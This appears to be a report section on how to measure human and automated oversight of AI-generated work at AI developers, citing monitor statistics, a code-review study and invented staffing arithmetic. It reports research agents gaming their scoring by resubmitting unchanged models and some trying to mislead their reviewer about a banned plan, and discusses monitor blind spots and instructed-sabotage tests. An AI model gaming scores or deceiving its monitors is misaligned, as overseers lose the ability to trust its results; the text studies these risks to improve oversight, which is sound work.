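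AI tools can let a small safety team check far more than before. According to Mint, every action by Anthropic's agents passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person.

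If each of those 50 cases takes four hours, reviewing them requires five full-time people. That headcount would badly understate the amount of checking, because software examines every action. But the number of people needed depends on how many cases Anthropic chooses to escalate. If it escalated 1% of flagged transcripts instead of 0.05%, it would need 100 people. A small team could therefore mean that the monitoring is efficient or that the bar for involving a person is too high. The published figures don't show how many of the other 99,950 transcripts a person should have read.

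Agents also increase the amount of work to be checked. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the quality of the code had not changed, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. If he is right, a company that kept the same share of its staff on safety would have more than twice as much research for each safety employee to check, though agents might also help check it. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

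### Code review under an AI mandate

The best detailed evidence on what happens to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at an ordinary mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code, and the study tracked 196,212 of them. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

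The first three rows of the table set early 2025 at 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing them | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 100 | about 200 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, it later handled 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99 (32% of 310), while the number with a written human comment rose only from 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, which rose by half. A staffing report would have made this look like an improvement because it would have shown only the increase in reviewers.

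He and colleagues found the same pattern among individual reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers could check only a limited number of changes carefully and approved the extra ones quickly, although a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading a change closely.

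The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written changes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The measures are even less informative about the flaws that matter most at an AI developer, because people reverse a change only after noticing that it is harmful.

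It is also unclear whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

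### How the human load depends on automation

Suppose an AI developer's safety team has 30 people who review 3,000 pieces of work a year, or 100 each. The team grows 20% to 36, while the work to review triples to 9,000 pieces. If automated review handles half of it, the team must review the other 4,500, or 125 each. Each person's load has risen 25%, even though the team grew and nobody left.

If automated review handles a share *a* of the work, each person's new load is 3 × (1 − *a*) ÷ 1.2 times the old one.

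| Share automated | Pieces left for people | Pieces per person | Change in load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,000 | 250 | +150% |
| 40% | 5,400 | 150 | +50% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 125 | +25% |
| 60% | 3,600 | 100 | none |
| 80% | 1,800 | 50 | −50% |
| 90% | 900 | 25 | −75% |

The same 20% growth in staff can therefore mean that each person's load is two and a half times as heavy or only a quarter as heavy, depending on how many cases the automated reviewer takes. The load per person stays the same if the automated reviewer takes 60% of cases, or 75% if it passes one in five of its cases back to a person.

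When software handles most of the work, each person's load depends more on the software's share than on the number of staff. If that share is 90%, losing six of the 36 people would raise the load from 25 pieces each to 30. If all 36 stayed but the team found the software unreliable for some kinds of work and cut its share to 80%, the load would double to 50. A turnover rate would reflect the six departures but not the much larger effect of cutting the software's share.

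### Whether automated review counts as capacity

These calculations assume that once software has reviewed something, no person needs to. That is doubtful if the reviewing model shares the faults of the model that did the work, since both may miss the same flaws in an experiment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot, which would leave a developer wrongly confident that its model was safe. This could happen even if no model tried to sabotage the research. Their argument is plausible, but it does not show how common such errors are.

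In the invented example, an automated reviewer checks 60% of the output, or 5,400 pieces of work. Suppose 2% of these, or 108, have a serious flaw, and the reviewer catches 90% of flaws in tests. It should miss about 11. But if it has a blind spot for a third of the flaws and catches only 20% of those, it would miss about 36. The company would still expect 11 misses if it had tested the reviewer only on flaws outside the blind spot. A second review by the same model would probably catch few of the flaws in the blind spot that the first review missed.

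*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows both the promise of automation and this difficulty. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in smaller models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the smaller model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

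The researchers also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the hardware for training, while the people earned $150 an hour. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The study also covered only problems that existing tests can measure.

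A small safety team with such agents could try many more fixes than you would expect from its headcount, but someone has to check them. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. At one hour each, reading them all would take one person about 11 months. Chen and colleagues therefore had Opus 4.8 inspect the code for each method before training, and used automated monitoring afterwards to look for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan.

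Opus 4.8 was both researcher and reviewer, and it also made the final judgement on suspected cheating. The true rate could be higher than 2.4% if the model overlooks some kinds of cheating in its own work. But some safeguards did not depend on the model's judgement. For instance, the operating system kept the agents from accessing the unseen test data.

There is still a good case for counting automated review as capacity. It caught real attempts to cheat, and the realistic alternative is often no review. Human reviewers also share blind spots with the colleagues whose work they check, and the silent approvals in He and colleagues' study show that a human reviewer's name on a change does not guarantee close attention. Chan and colleagues add that agents leave detailed logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

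It would be reasonable to count automated review separately from staff and to report its measured catch rate. Chan and colleagues propose an experiment that could supply this rate. A company instructs a model to sabotage research in a controlled setting and records how much of the sabotage its oversight systems detect. To look for shared blind spots, the company could compare how much is detected by a reviewer from the same model family as the saboteur, by an unrelated model, and by people. The result would still be uncertain, because instructed sabotage may look different from mistakes or misconduct that arise without instruction.

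### Time spent and defects caught

Two of Chan and colleagues' metrics are more direct measures of the oversight people achieve than headcount is. One is time allocation, for which software would classify what researchers do on their screens, with separate categories for reviewing AI output and correcting it. If a team's output tripled while its reviewing hours stayed flat, managers would know that each piece of work was getting less attention. At the company He and colleagues studied, such a record might have shown whether reviewers spent minutes or seconds on the silent approvals.

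The hours spent on checking don't measure how good it was. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the software would miss mental effort and thinking away from the computer, and that employees may object to the surveillance. Staff time may also shift because a company changes its priorities.

Oversight retrospectives come closest to measuring whether review works. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated code, analyses and training logs and record who or what reviewed each item, which defects it had, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, afterwards or only once the work was in use. A rising defect rate would suggest a growing oversight gap.

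This metric also takes the most work to collect of the five. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a research result, and a flaw may emerge long after publication. Existing checks may also be better at finding human errors than AI errors. Companies probably review their riskiest work most closely, so the work that gets the most attention could look the worst, as in the nursing studies. Choosing at random which work gets a closer review would avoid this problem.

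Measuring missed flaws also takes a large sample when flaws are rare. If people rechecked 500 of the 5,400 pieces in the invented example, they would expect to find about one missed flaw if the reviewer had no blind spot and about three if it did. Those counts are too close to tell apart reliably.

### Decisions and computing power

Chan and colleagues propose measuring AI's part in high-stakes decisions by surveying the researchers involved each time a company approves something like a large training run. The researchers would report whether an AI system had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and what human oversight it had. A safety team could keep all its members while increasingly approving conclusions reached by an AI system. Heavier AI use in high-stakes decisions would be especially worrying if defects in AI-generated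 work were also rising.

Answers would be subjective, and staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. METR (2026) found similar weaknesses in a survey about model use when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report based partly on that survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

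Compute records can reflect automated work that a headcount leaves out. Chan and colleagues propose dividing a company's computing power among activities such as training, evaluation and running internal agents. A shift towards internal agents could mean more automation, but could also result from changes in efficiency or the market. Companies may also classify the same work differently.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development went to safety work in one sample week in July 2026. In the part of that research and development driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes both shares as going to "safety monitoring", a narrower category. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as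 much computing power as training a leading model. The 6% is therefore a poor guide to how much effort the company puts into safety, though a series of such figures could reveal a sudden cut.

Companies would have to collect most of these figures themselves, and outsiders would struggle to verify them. Chan and colleagues also concede that many of the metrics lag behind automation, so there may be little time left to respond once they look alarming.
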